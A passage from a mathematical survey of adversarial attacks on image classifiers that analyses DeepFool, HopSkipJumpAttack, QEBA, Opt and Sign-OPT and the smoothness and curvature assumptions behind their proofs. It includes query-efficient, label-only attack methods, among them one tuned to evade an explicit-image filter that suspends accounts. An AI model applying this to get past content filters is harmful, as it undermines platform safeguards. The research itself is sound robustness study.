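If q = 1/2, this equals 1/2 again. If q is below 1/2, it shrinks quickly, for example from 0.125 to 0.010 after one step and 0.00005 after two.

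Under this condition, the steps add up to no more than the upper bound on r. Before its final 2 per cent extension, two-class DeepFool's perturbation is therefore longer than the shortest one by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the two bounds, which is about 1.14 for q = 0.125 and 2.41 for q = 1/2.

DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes, so repeated linearisation corrects steps that fall short but not steps that go too far, such as the one from (1, 2) across the parabola.

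In the 2015 experiments, the perturbations DeepFool used to fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier, averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's Euclidean length. The fast gradient sign method, with a step size large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of images, averaged 4.7 per cent. On a smaller network, DeepFool needed 2.3 per cent and a much slower optimisation attack needed 2.4 per cent. All these figures are upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary. Finding the exact minimum is intractable for deep networks, as *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* notes, so the experiments can't show how close DeepFool came to it.

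### A distance theorem for quadratic functions

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved a theorem whose lower bound looks the same but rests on a stronger assumption. They consider two classes and a training loss that changes the label when it exceeds a threshold. To match the notation here, let f be the threshold minus the loss. Let ν > 0 be the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at x, u the corresponding unit eigenvector, and a = |∇f(x)·u|. The theorem states that

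(√(g² + 2νm) − g)/ν ≤ r* ≤ (√(a² + 2νm) − a)/ν,

where r* is the distance to the boundary of the loss's quadratic approximation at x.

This r* is guaranteed to equal r only if f is exactly quadratic between x and the boundary. For example, 1 − x₁ − 10x₁³ has zero second derivative at the origin, so its quadratic approximation is linear and places the boundary at distance 1, but the true distance is 0.39. The eigenvalue ν describes the bending at only one point. If we replace it with an L that limits the bending over the whole region, the lower bound becomes valid for f itself.

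The upper bound comes from moving along u. In the quadratic model, the margin curves down along u indefinitely, so it must reach zero, and the theorem therefore needs no condition such as 2Lm ≤ g². A real network's margin may stop curving down before it reaches zero.

The two bounds coincide when the gradient is parallel to u. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the absolute cosine between the gradient and u averaged 0.43, against about 0.02 for two random directions. At 0.43, the upper bound can be up to 2.3 times the lower one. Further training on adversarial examples raised the average to 0.90. With m and g fixed, both bounds shrink as ν grows, which is the paper's argument for training networks to have low curvature.

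### Random directions

Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the label. Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance r with unit normal n, and let v be a random unit vector. The line through x along v meets the plane at distance

r/|n·v|.

Since the squares of v's d coordinates sum to 1, n·v is typically about 1/√d in size, so the line meets the plane at a distance of about r√d, which is 55r for d = 3,072. The median distance is higher, about 82r, but in one direction out of twenty the distance is about 28r or less.

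*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* observes that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations but fairly robust to random noise, and concludes that the boundary is close to an input in a few directions and farther away in most. The same is true of a flat boundary, so the observation isn't evidence that the boundary is highly curved.

Curvature matters more for random noise than for the shortest perturbation, because random noise moves the input much farther sideways. At a sideways distance of r√d, a boundary with curvature κ in that direction is about κr²d/2 from its tangent plane. This gap is small compared with r only if κr is much smaller than 2/d.

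For example, suppose the correct class fills a ball of radius 10r and d = 3,072. A random line from x leaves the ball after about 4.4r rather than 55r. If instead the rival class fills a ball, more than half of random lines from x miss it unless its radius exceeds about 13,500r.

A ball's surface curves equally in every tangent direction, but for other boundaries the average curvature is a better guide than the largest. The curvature along a random unit tangent vector u is Σκᵢuᵢ², and each uᵢ² averages 1/(d − 1), so the expected curvature is the mean of the principal curvatures. If only one of them, κ₁, is nonzero, then at a sideways distance of r√d the boundary moves away from the plane by only about κ₁r²/2 on average, independent of d. With κ₁r = 0.1, this is 5 per cent of r. If all the principal curvatures were this large, the same calculation would give 154r, far beyond the range where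 the approximation applies.

A mean curvature of zero doesn't guarantee flatness. If half the principal curvatures are κ and half are −κ, the curvature in a random direction still has a magnitude of about κ√(2/d). With κr = 0.1, that moves the boundary by about 4r.

### Theorems and experiments on random noise

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies attacks restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. With k = 1 the perturbation must lie along one random direction, and with k = d it is unrestricted. If the boundary is a plane at distance r from the input, the shortest perturbation in the subspace that reaches it has length about r√(d/k), because the projection of the plane's unit normal onto the subspace has length about √(k/d).

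For a curved boundary, they define κ as the inverse of the largest radius at which a ball can roll along both sides. Their theorem for two classes requires

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(k/d)

and then places the shortest perturbation in the subspace between 0.875√ζ₁·r√(d/k) and 1.45√ζ₂·r√(d/k), with high probability. The factors ζ₁ ≤ 1 and ζ₂ ≥ 1 depend on k and on the allowed probability of failure.

The proof uses the two balls at the nearest boundary point in place of the boundary. At an angle θ from the normal, the distance to a ball exceeds the distance to the plane by a fraction of at most 2.25κr·tan²θ. For a random subspace, tan²θ is about d/k.

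The condition is much harder to meet when k is small. With d = 3,072 and a 20 per cent chance of failure, ζ₂ is about 1.28 for k = 250, and the balls need a radius of about 80r. For k = 1, ζ₂ is about 1,090 and the balls need a radius of about 17 million r. Even if they have it, the theorem only places the distance between 0.27r√d and 48r√d. The theorem is therefore informative about subspaces of moderate dimension but gives little information about a single random direction.

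With more than two classes, the condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, so the corners where competing classes tie don't violate it. The theorem also excludes competing classes whose boundaries are too far away to affect the result.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, for k/d between 1 and 1/100. The average ratio of the measured distance to r√(d/k) was between 1.00 and 1.10. They didn't test k = 1 in this comparison. They also didn't measure κ, which they considered difficult to approximate in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary along random directions, and these sections looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met. Such sections show typical curvature, whereas κ describes the worst case. A boundary with a few strongly curved directions could have produced nearly the same results,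 so the agreement doesn't show that the theorem's condition held.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, replaced the curvature condition with one about labels. The condition uses two planes parallel to the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point, at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from x. Within distance η of x, every point before the first plane must have the same label as x, and every point beyond the second must have a different one. The boundary may be rough between the planes and doesn't have to be twice differentiable. The results still hold if the condition is met only with high probability, which suits a boundary that bends sharply in a few directions.

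Suppose the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball, and consider the ball's radius at which a small fraction ε of noise vectors change the label. This radius lies between (1 − γ)c₁r√d and (1 + γ)c₂r√d, where c₁ and c₂ depend only on ε, if η is large enough for the two planes to confine the boundary out to a distance of order r√d. Tangent balls of radius about rd/(2γ) would guarantee this confinement. For d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, that radius is roughly 15,000r.

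The paper also covers noise that changes each pixel by an independent random amount up to some maximum. The factor is still of order √d if the normal points in a typical direction. But if the classifier uses only one pixel, the factor is 1, because the other pixels' noise has no effect.

Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear digit classifier and used it to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19, a deep image network, on 200 photographs. The predictions were close for every type of noise they tried. On 8,000 photographs, the same formula closely approximated how coarsely one can round the pixel values before the label changes, and most images kept their label at 3 bits. They measured r, the distance to the boundary, with the DeepFool attack, so the results support the formula for the distance that an attack finds, which may be longer than the true one.

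The formula was less accurate for noise that affects only nearly white pixels. Across 30,000 photographs, the ratio of tolerated noise to r mostly stayed between √d/2 and 2√d, but it could exceed 2√d for images with large white areas. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, in which case the boundary's normal isn't a random direction relative to the noise.

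## How well can labels alone reveal the boundary's direction?

Unlike DeepFool, a label-only attacker can't compute the gradient of f. But near a point x on the boundary, a point's label depends mostly on which side of the tangent plane it lies, so the attacker can estimate the plane from labels. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJumpAttack does this by testing random directions.

### Averaging signed directions

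Let n be the unit normal at x, pointing into the correct class's region. The attacker estimates n in four steps:

1. Draw B random unit vectors u₁, …, u_B, uniformly over all directions.
2. Query the label at each point x + δu_b.
3. Set φ_b = 1 if the label is the correct class and φ_b = −1 if it isn't.
4. Average the vectors φ_b·u_b.

Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their average points into the adversarial region.

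Suppose the boundary is a plane, and let θ be the angle between a probe u and n. The label gives the sign of cos θ. Multiplying each probe by its label reverses the probes with negative labels, so that all of them point to the same side of the boundary as n. Their components parallel to the boundary cancel on average, leaving n times the average of |cos θ|.

In high dimensions, cos θ is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so |cos θ| averages about √(2/(πd)), or 0.014 for d = 3,072. The expected estimate points in exactly the right direction, but it is very short because nearly all random directions are almost parallel to the plane.

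### Only a thin band of directions can mislead

If the boundary is curved, some labels will disagree with the plane, but only for probes that land outside both tangent balls, within δ²/(2R) of the plane. A probe lands at distance δ|cos θ| from the plane, so its label must match the plane's prediction whenever

|cos θ| > w, where w = δ/(2R) = Lδ/(2g).

Only probes in the band |cos θ| ≤ w, close to the tangent plane, can have a misleading label. When w is small compared with 1/√d, the band contains a share of about

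w√(2d/π)

of all directions, or 44w for d = 3,072. A band with w = 0.001 thus holds 4.4 per cent of them.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on the angle between the expected estimate and the gradient:

cosine ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8g²).

The right-hand side is positive only if Lδ/g is below 0.94/d, which is about 0.0003 for d = 3,072. To keep the bound useful, δ has to be of order g/(Ld).

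This requirement comes from the proof, which counts every vector in the band as an error of length 1. The correct part of the estimate has length only about 0.8/√d, so the band's share of directions must be far below 1/√d. But a wrong label in the band causes a much smaller error. It changes that probe's contribution to the average along n by 2|cos θ|, which is at most 2w. Perpendicular to n, the worst case is that all the labels in the band favour one tangent direction t. Even then, the average size of u·t is only about 0.8/√d, the same as the average of |cos θ| over all probes.

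Let p be the band's share of directions. The sideways error is at most about 0.8p/√d, and the component along n is at least 0.8/√d times 2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1. If that last factor is positive, the angle between the expected estimate and n satisfies

tan(angle) ≤ p/(2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1),

apart from a correction of relative size 1/(2d). For small w the angle is at most about p radians. So δ of order g/(L√d) is enough, which for d = 3,072 is 55 times the order that Theorem 2 asks for. The table compares the two bounds at this dimension.

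| Lδ/g | Share of directions in the band | Cosine guaranteed by Theorem 2 | Cosine guaranteed by the sharper count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.89 | above 0.999 |
| 0.0003 | 0.7% | 0.04 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | none | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 22% | none | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 42% | none | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 73% | none | 0.11 |

The sharper count also repairs a small gap in the published proof. The proof's last step derives a bound on the cosine between two vectors from a bound on their difference, but this derivation is valid only if the vectors have equal length.

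Both bounds assume the worst-case curvature, but the effect on random probes depends mostly on the average curvature, as it does for random noise. If only one principal curvature is nonzero and equals 1/R, the band where labels are misleading is about d times thinner than the bounds imply.

Some curved boundaries cause no error in the expected direction. If the correct class fills a ball, the boundary curves equally in every tangent direction, so the sideways components cancel and the expected estimate points exactly along n. The curvature still shortens the expected estimate, which makes it harder to distinguish from the noise in a finite sample. With Lδ/g = 0.04, only 13 per cent of the probes land inside the ball, and the expected estimate is 46 per cent shorter than for a plane.

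### A hundred probes give a rough direction

Theorem 2 describes the average over infinitely many probes. For the finite number that an attacker can afford, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, bound the expected cosine instead. They assume that the B probes are orthogonal to each other. When the probes come from the whole input space, the case their Lemma 1 covers,

(2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1)·c√(B/d) ≤ expected cosine ≤ c√(B/d),

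where c lies between 2/π and 1 and is close to 0.80 in high dimensions.

The proof uses the fact that a sum of B orthogonal unit vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, always has length √B. The cosine between this sum and n is therefore the sum of the terms φ_b·cos θ_b, divided by √B. The expected value of this cosine is √B times the expected value of a single term. If every label agrees with the plane, a term averages 0.80/√d, which gives the upper bound. If every label in the band is wrong, that average shrinks by the factor in brackets, which gives the lower bound. Because the length of the sum is fixed, the proof doesn't need to bound the sideways error separately.

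The lower bound is positive when Lδ/g is below about 2.35/√d, or 0.04 for d = 3,072. This threshold is more than a hundred times the limit in Theorem 2, but the two results concern different questions. Even when the probe radius makes the expected estimate nearly perfect, an estimate from 100 probes may still have a poor direction.

With B = 100 probes in d = 3,072 dimensions, the expected cosine is only 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees, even if the boundary is perfectly flat. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, where d = 150,528, Li and colleagues give a cosine of about 0.02. Shrinking δ can't help, because this error comes from using too few probes. Curvature matters little by comparison. At δ = g/(L√d), it can reduce the expected cosine by at most about a quarter, from 0.14 to 0.11.

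The cosine grows with the square root of B, so adding probes improves it slowly. For a flat boundary with d = 3,072, the cosine is 0.46 with 1,000 orthogonal probes and 0.80 with a full set of 3,072. A score-based attacker would get the gradient almost exactly with about as many queries as the full set. HopSkipJumpAttack draws its probes independently. This makes little difference at B = 100, but at B = 3,072 it lowers the cosine from 0.80 to 0.62. Independent probes can exceed 0.80 with more queries, and reach 0.9 after about 20,000.

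A cosine of 0.14 is still ten times the average size for a single random direction. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider how many random sign patterns an attacker would have to draw to find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. For d = 3,072, a normal approximation gives about 50 million draws for an even chance, and their own bound is far higher. On a flat boundary, averaging the labels of 100 probes gives a cosine above 0.1.

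An attack does not need an accurate gradient either. Liu and colleagues cite results for a score-based attack that succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time with the correct signs for just the top 20 to 30 per cent of gradient coordinates. They still consider the number of queries needed to estimate normals a weakness, and they describe other attacks that avoid estimating them. One of these, RayS, flips the signs of blocks of pixels and keeps each change that brings the boundary closer.

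### The probe radius can also be too small

So far we have assumed that x is exactly on the boundary, where reducing δ can only improve the labels. In practice, the attacker finds x by binary search between an adversarial image and the original, and the search stops a small distance e from the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance e from x. A probe crosses the plane only if it moves more than e towards it, so all probes with |cos θ| < e/δ have the same label as x. Since |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d, the labels are informative only if δ is at least of order e√d. At δ = e√d, 84 per cent of probes have the same label as x. At a quarter of that radius, only about one probe in 30,000 has a different label, so a batch of 100 will almost certainly all have the same label.

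Together with the limit from curvature, this gives a window for the probe radius:

e√d ≪ δ ≪ g/(L√d).

A good probe radius δ exists only if the point misses the boundary by a distance e well below g/(Ld), or R/d. The best radius balances two errors. The miss shifts the boundary by e relative to the probes, and bending shifts it by up to δ²/(2R). The sum of these shifts is smallest relative to δ when δ = √(2Re). An attacker can't compute this radius because R is unknown.

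Chen and colleagues instead set δ = D/d, where D is the distance between the current adversarial image and the original. They continue the binary search until the remaining interval is at most D/d^1.5 long, which takes about 18 queries for d = 3,072. Since e is then at most D/d^1.5, e√d never exceeds δ, so the lower condition holds, though only barely in the worst case.

They correct for this worst case by subtracting the average label from every φ_b before averaging. If 84 per cent of the labels are the same, the common label mostly adds noise. With 100 probes and d = 3,072, the uncorrected estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.09. Subtracting the average raises it to 0.12, close to the 0.14 for a point exactly on the boundary. Their Theorem 3 shows that this correction reduces the variance when the labels are sufficiently unbalanced.

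Whether δ = D/d also meets the upper condition depends on the classifier. Theorem 2 is useful only if D is below 0.94R, so the tangent balls at x must have a radius larger than the distance to the original image. The sharper count guarantees a cosine of at least 0.89 for the expected estimate under a much weaker condition, that D is at most R√d, or about 55R for d = 3,072.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of probe radius on a network trained on CIFAR-10, where they could compare the estimates with the true gradient. Their reference radius was 10D/d for a search interval of D/d^1.5, ten times the radius in their algorithm. They also tried radii 10 and 100 times smaller and larger. The reference radius gave the highest average cosine, as expected if a radius can be either too small or too large. Because the radii were a factor of ten apart, the test shows only roughly where the usable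 range begins and ends.

### Rounding the inputs

These calculations treat pixel values as real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 grey levels, spaced 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding to these levels removes any change to a pixel smaller than half a step. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) notes this effect in connection with a defence based on it.

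The recommended probes are far below that limit. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance from the original was 0.56 for one of the networks, so δ = D/d is about 0.00018. A probe of that length concentrated in a single pixel value would change it by less than a twentieth of a grey level. Spread over all 3,072 values, the typical change is about 600 times smaller than half a grey level.

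If x is an image that the file format can store, every probe therefore rounds back to x, and all queries return the same label. If x lies between grid points, the attacker still can't recover the direction of n, because the boundary of the rounded classifier consists of small flat faces, each perpendicular to one pixel's axis. The labels then mainly reveal which pixel is about to change its grey level.

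An attacker could round x first and use larger probes. Rounding moves each pixel by up to half a level, which typically moves x by about 0.0011 along n. With e = 0.0011, the probe radius must be at least of order e√d = 0.06, more than 300 times the recommended value. A suitable radius then exists only if R is well above de = 3.5, six times the distance to the original. The attacker could reduce e by adjusting single pixels, but this takes more queries.

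*RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, found that black-box attacks did better when they rounded after every iteration than when they rounded once at the end. HopSkipJumpAttack can succeed despite rounding, as it did against a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, although that classifier has no gradient to estimate.

### Probing fewer dimensions

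The expected cosine depends on B/d, so an attacker can also improve it by reducing d. Li and colleagues draw the probes from an n-dimensional subspace of the input space. Let ρ be the length of the gradient's projection onto this subspace, divided by the gradient's full length. On a flat boundary, the expected cosine is then

c·ρ√(B/n).

Compared with probing the whole space, this is a gain of ρ√(d/n). A random subspace brings no gain, because its ρ is about √(n/d). The attacker has to guess a subspace that contains an unusually large part of the gradient. QEBA offers three guesses:

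- enlarged versions of small images, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients
- low-frequency patterns
- the main components of gradients from other networks to which the attacker has full access

For photographs, the paper reports ρ = 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. With these values, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.04 for 100 probes, twice the value for the whole space. The paper gives a cosine of about 0.06.

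For curved boundaries, Li and colleagues multiply by the same bracketed factor as before, but replace d with n and keep w = Lδ/(2g). This is too optimistic, because the margin's slope inside the subspace is only ρg, so the misleading band extends to Lδ/(2ρg). The band is therefore wider when the subspace contains less of the gradient. With the corrected width, and if L stays the same, the largest allowable δ grows by the same factor as the cosine, ρ√(d/n).

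Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, use the correct slope and allow the set of probes to be curved. A function P maps n-dimensional vectors to images, and the attacker varies its input. The analysis makes four assumptions:

- P is Lipschitz and smooth near the chosen input, with constants K_P and L_P.
- The margin is Lipschitz and smooth near the corresponding image, with constants K and L.
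- That image is exactly on the boundary.
- The probe directions are orthogonal.

A probe's label can then differ from the linear prediction only if the predicted change in the margin, per unit of δ, is at most

ω = δ(K·L_P/2 + L·K_P²/2 + δL·K_P·L_P/2 + δ²L·L_P²/8).

If P is linear, L_P is zero and only the second term remains. With K_P = 1, that term is δL/2, which is the condition for an ordinary subspace. The first term is the only one in any of these estimates that involves the margin's Lipschitz constant K. When P is nonlinear, the image moves off the straight line that the linear prediction assumes, and the resulting error in the margin can be as large as K times that displacement.

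The paper proves that some curved maps guarantee a higher cosine than a given linear one, because their bending partly cancels the boundary's. This holds even though the formula seems to favour linear maps. The proof constructs such a map from the margin function, which a label-only attacker doesn't know, and the paper leaves open how to find one efficiently. The researchers instead train generative networks on gradients from reference models.

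On a face-attribute classifier, one of these networks, a GAN, brought the mean squared error below 0.0001 within a few hundred queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack needed more than 10,000. But where the gradients had more complex patterns, the GAN-based attack soon stopped improving. Across the experiments, attacks with a higher measured cosine reached small perturbations sooner, which supports using the cosine as a measure of quality but doesn't test the smoothness assumption. The paper claims that neural networks have a local smoothness constant under a generalised derivative, but no finite constant exists at the kinks of a ReLU network.

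Neither projection analysis includes the miss distance e, so neither gives a lower limit for δ. *BlackboxBench* (2023) lists PSBA, a later attack in the same line of work, which searches for the best number of dimensions while it runs.

### When one label costs more than the other

About half of HopSkipJumpAttack's probes land on the original class's side of the boundary, which is a problem if those queries carry a penalty. For example, a social network that filters explicit images may suspend an account after five to ten flagged uploads. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) adapt the estimator to such cases by moving the centre of the probes slightly into the adversarial region, so that fewer of them trigger the filter.

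They decide against assuming an L-smooth margin because it would complicate the analysis and might add parameters that depend on L. Instead, they assume the margin is exactly linear around the boundary point, so the share q of cheap labels follows from the size of a spherical cap. The best weights are 1 − q for each cheap label and −q for each expensive one, which has the same effect as subtracting the average label.

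On a flat boundary with d = 3,072, moving the centre 0.023δ towards the adversarial side makes 90 per cent of the labels cheap. Each probe then gives less information, so the attacker needs 1.9 times as many to reach the same cosine. But if an expensive query costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the total cost still falls by 60 per cent. In Salmani and colleagues' experiments with cost ratios of 100 and 1,000, the new estimator alone reduced the median perturbation by about 40 per cent for the same total cost.

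The required shift is small, so the calculation is sensitive to bending. At distance δ, the boundary can be up to wδ away from its tangent plane. If w is near 0.023 (Lδ/g of about 0.046), bending alone could cancel or double the shift. Assuming linearity therefore implicitly requires δ to be well below g/(L√d), a condition of the same order as QEBA's.

Salmani and colleagues report that the share of cheap labels in practice closely follows their formula. This suggests that the boundary's average bending was small at the probe radii they used, but it is weak evidence about the few most curved directions. They acknowledge that the boundary may not be locally linear for some models, which could make the gradient estimates less accurate.

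The paper also replaces binary search with a search that tests points closer to the adversarial end of the interval, so that fewer queries land on the higher-cost side. The cost analysis assumes only that the boundary crossing is equally likely to be anywhere along the path, with no condition on slope or curvature. At a cost ratio of 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the modified search.

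## Do the smoothness assumptions make a whole attack converge?

A label-only attack has to find the boundary's normal and then use it, round after round, to bring the adversarial image closer to the original. Chen and colleagues prove that HopSkipJumpAttack makes this progress only for a simplified version that knows the true gradient.

### What HopSkipJumpAttack's theorem claims

Let x* be the original image, x_t the boundary point at round t, and D_t the distance between them. Each round of the simplified attack has two moves:

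1. Step from x_t straight into the adversarial region, along −n, by a length D_t·t^(−q).
2. Return along the straight line towards x* until the label changes. The new boundary point is x_{t+1}.

Let ψ_t be the angle between −n and the direction from the original image x* to x_t. When ψ_t is zero, the line from x* to x_t meets the boundary at a right angle. The point x_t is then stationary, which means that a small move along the boundary doesn't change, to first order, the distance to x*.

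Theorem 1 assumes a binary classifier with a twice-differentiable margin. The gradient must be L-Lipschitz in the ball around x* that reaches out to the starting point, and its norm must stay above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary. For any q between 1/2 and 1, the theorem then claims that

1 − cos ψ_t ≤ c·t^(q−1).

This is a slow rate. Making the bound ten times smaller takes more than a hundred times as many rounds.

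On a flat boundary the true rate is much faster. With steps of length D_t/√t, an attack that starts at an angle of 80 degrees reaches 40 degrees after one round, 24 after two and 1.5 after ten, when its distance is 0.03 per cent above the minimum.

The actual attack uses D_t/√t too, although q = 1/2 lies just outside the theorem's range. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, this step length did better than D_t/t, D_t or a fixed length.

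The theorem doesn't cover errors in the estimated direction, which matter more than the choice of q. By a rough calculation, these errors still leave the attack about 11 per cent beyond the minimum distance after 25,000 queries on a flat boundary. This assumes d = 3,072, a random starting direction and HopSkipJumpAttack's usual batch sizes.

### The constant depends on the network

The proof applies Taylor's theorem between x_t and x_{t+1}, where the margin is zero in both cases. Write η = t^(−q) and r = cos ψ_t. The resulting bound is

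D_{t+1}²/D_t² ≤ [(r + ηb)/(r + η(1 + b))]²·(1 + 2ηr + η²), where b = 3LD_t/(2g) = 3D_t/(2R).

If b = 0, this is the exact formula for a flat boundary. As b grows, the bound guarantees a smaller reduction in distance. For r = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is 12 per cent when b = 0, but only 1.2 per cent when D_t is about 7 times R. When D_t is 67 times R, the bound allows the distance to grow by up to 4 per cent.

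Chen and colleagues call c a universal constant, but it must depend on LD/g. Their lower limit on the gradient norm keeps this ratio finite but doesn't determine how large it is.

Their derivation also needs the second derivative of f to be zero or negative along the return path, which the assumptions don't guarantee. The tangent balls offer a way round this. The return path starts inside the ball on the adversarial side and can't meet the boundary until it leaves that ball. Once the steps are short compared with R, this gives

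D_{t+1}/D_t ≤ 1 − η(1 − cos ψ_t) + Cη²,

where C depends on D_t/R.

### A convergent sum doesn't give a rate

The distance D_t can never fall below the distance from x* to the nearest boundary point. The total progress is therefore limited, and since the sum of t^(−2q) is finite for q > 1/2, the sum of

t^(−q)(1 − cos ψ_t)

over all rounds must be finite too.

Chen and colleagues then infer that these terms are o(1/t), meaning they shrink faster than 1/t. That would give the claimed rate, but the inference is wrong. For example, let a_t = 1/t when t is a perfect square and zero otherwise. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6, but t·a_t equals 1 at every square, so a_t is not o(1/t). The inference would hold if the terms never increased, but the proof doesn't establish that.

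The rate still holds for the best of the first T rounds, though a label-only attacker can't tell which round that is. The sum of t^(−q) over those rounds grows like T^(1−q), so the smallest value of 1 − cos ψ_t among them is at most a constant times T^(q−1).

The attack still converges, though without a rate for each individual round. Apart from jumps whose total length is finite, x_t moves by at most a constant times t^(−q) per round, and the normal turns only gradually as x_t moves. If the angle ψ_t kept returning to some fixed size, each return would therefore last long enough to add a fixed amount to the sum. Because the sum is finite, there can be only finitely many such returns, so ψ_t tends to zero.

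### A stationary point may not be the nearest one

Let y be a stationary point at distance D from x*. If the boundary has principal curvature κ in some tangent direction, then moving sideways by a small distance u along it changes the squared distance to x* from D² to about

D² + (1 + κD)u².

For y to be a local minimum, every principal curvature must be at least −1/D, and it is sufficient that they are all strictly greater than −1/D. This means the boundary cannot bend around the input more sharply than a sphere of radius D centred on the input.

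For example, suppose the correct class fills an ellipse with semi-axes of 2 and 1, and the input is at the centre. All four ends of the axes are stationary points. At the ends of the long axis, the curvature towards the input (2) exceeds the inverse distance (1/2), so moving either way along the boundary brings the attacker closer. An attack that starts there with exact gradients never leaves, but errors in an estimated direction would push it off.

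A local minimum can still be far from the nearest boundary point. In the slab between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, an input at x₁ = 0.5 is 0.5 from one wall and 1.5 from the other. The far wall is flat, so it passes the curvature test, but an attack that starts on that wall stays there and ends with a perturbation three times as long as the shortest one.

If D ≤ R, however, every stationary point is a nearest boundary point, because the ball of radius D around x* lies inside the tangent ball at y, where every input has the correct label. At the slab's far wall, R = 1 and D = 1.5, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues' bound for the direction estimate is useful only if D < 0.94R, and in that range every stationary point is a nearest boundary point.

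Local minima may affect targeted attacks more, because these start from an arbitrary image of the target class. Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason targeted attacks need more queries. On ImageNet photographs, the median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones. But reaching a particular class is also harder than reaching any wrong class, and the attack was still improving at 25,000 queries, so we can't infer from the gap how often it got stuck in a local minimum.

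### Minimising the distance along a ray

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack, known as Opt, that searches over directions instead of walking along the boundary. For a unit vector θ, let λ(θ) be the distance from x* to the first label change along that direction. Once an attacker has a point on each side of that change, they can measure λ(θ) by binary search, and so can minimise it over θ.

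We can find the gradient of λ from the fact that the margin stays zero at the boundary:

f(x* + λ(θ)θ) = 0.

Turn θ by a small vector w perpendicular to it. The boundary point moves by λw + (∇λ·w)θ, and the margin there must not change, so

∇λ·w = −λ(∇f·w)/(∇f·θ).

Since ∇f·θ = −g cos ψ, and ∇f·w is at most g sin ψ for a unit vector w, the gradient of the ray distance has length

‖∇λ‖ = λ tan ψ.

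It is zero exactly when ψ = 0, so Opt and HopSkipJumpAttack have the same stationary points. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the implicit function theorem to derive the corresponding relation between the two gradients. With this relation, they compute the gradient of λ by backpropagation on a substitute network, then use that gradient to guide the attack on the real network.

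### Where the ray distance stops being smooth

Cheng and colleagues prove that Opt needs at most order d/ε² iterations to bring the average squared gradient norm of λ down to ε². They assume that λ has a Lipschitz gradient, which the smoothness of f doesn't guarantee.

If the boundary is a plane at distance h, then L = 0 for a linear margin and λ = h/cos ψ. The second derivative of λ with respect to ψ is

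h(1 + sin²ψ)/cos³ψ,

which is h at ψ = 0, 14h at 60 degrees and 376h at 80 degrees. For a typical random starting direction with d = 3,072, it is about 340,000h. It grows without limit as the ray becomes parallel to the plane, and beyond that angle the ray never reaches the boundary. Ma and colleagues set λ to infinity there.

The ray distance can also jump. Suppose the input is at the origin, one rival region is a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0), and another fills everything beyond x₁ = 6. A ray at 19.5 degrees to the horizontal just touches the disc at a distance of 2.83. A slightly steeper ray misses it and travels about 6.36 to the second region. Both boundaries are smooth, and the margin

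f = (‖x − (3, 0)‖² − 1)(6 − x₁)

has a nonzero gradient on each of them. Yet λ is discontinuous, and its slope grows without limit as the ray approaches the edge of the disc from inside.

The Opt paper describes λ as "usually continuous" and supports this with two-dimensional examples. It also gives a slower rate, of order d²/ε³, for a λ that is Lipschitz but not smooth. Jumps and grazing rays violate the weaker Lipschitz condition too.

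The theorem also treats λ as a function on all of ℝ^d, although λ depends only on the direction of its argument. Any non-constant function of this kind is discontinuous at zero, so the assumption can hold only away from zero. Despite these problems, the algorithm can still work near a good direction, where the ray meets the boundary at a steep angle and small changes in direction keep the meeting point on the same part of the boundary.

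### One query per direction

Opt uses many queries because it runs a separate binary search for every direction it tries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces each search with a single query, which turns the ray slightly and tests the label at the old distance λ(θ). A wrong label means the new ray distance is at most the old one. A correct label suggests that it is longer, although the ray might have entered and left a region with a wrong label before reaching that point.

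Their theorem assumes that λ is smooth with a bounded gradient and that the gradient noise is symmetric with a single peak. After T rounds with Q probes each, it bounds the expected gradient norm by order

√d/√T + d/√Q.

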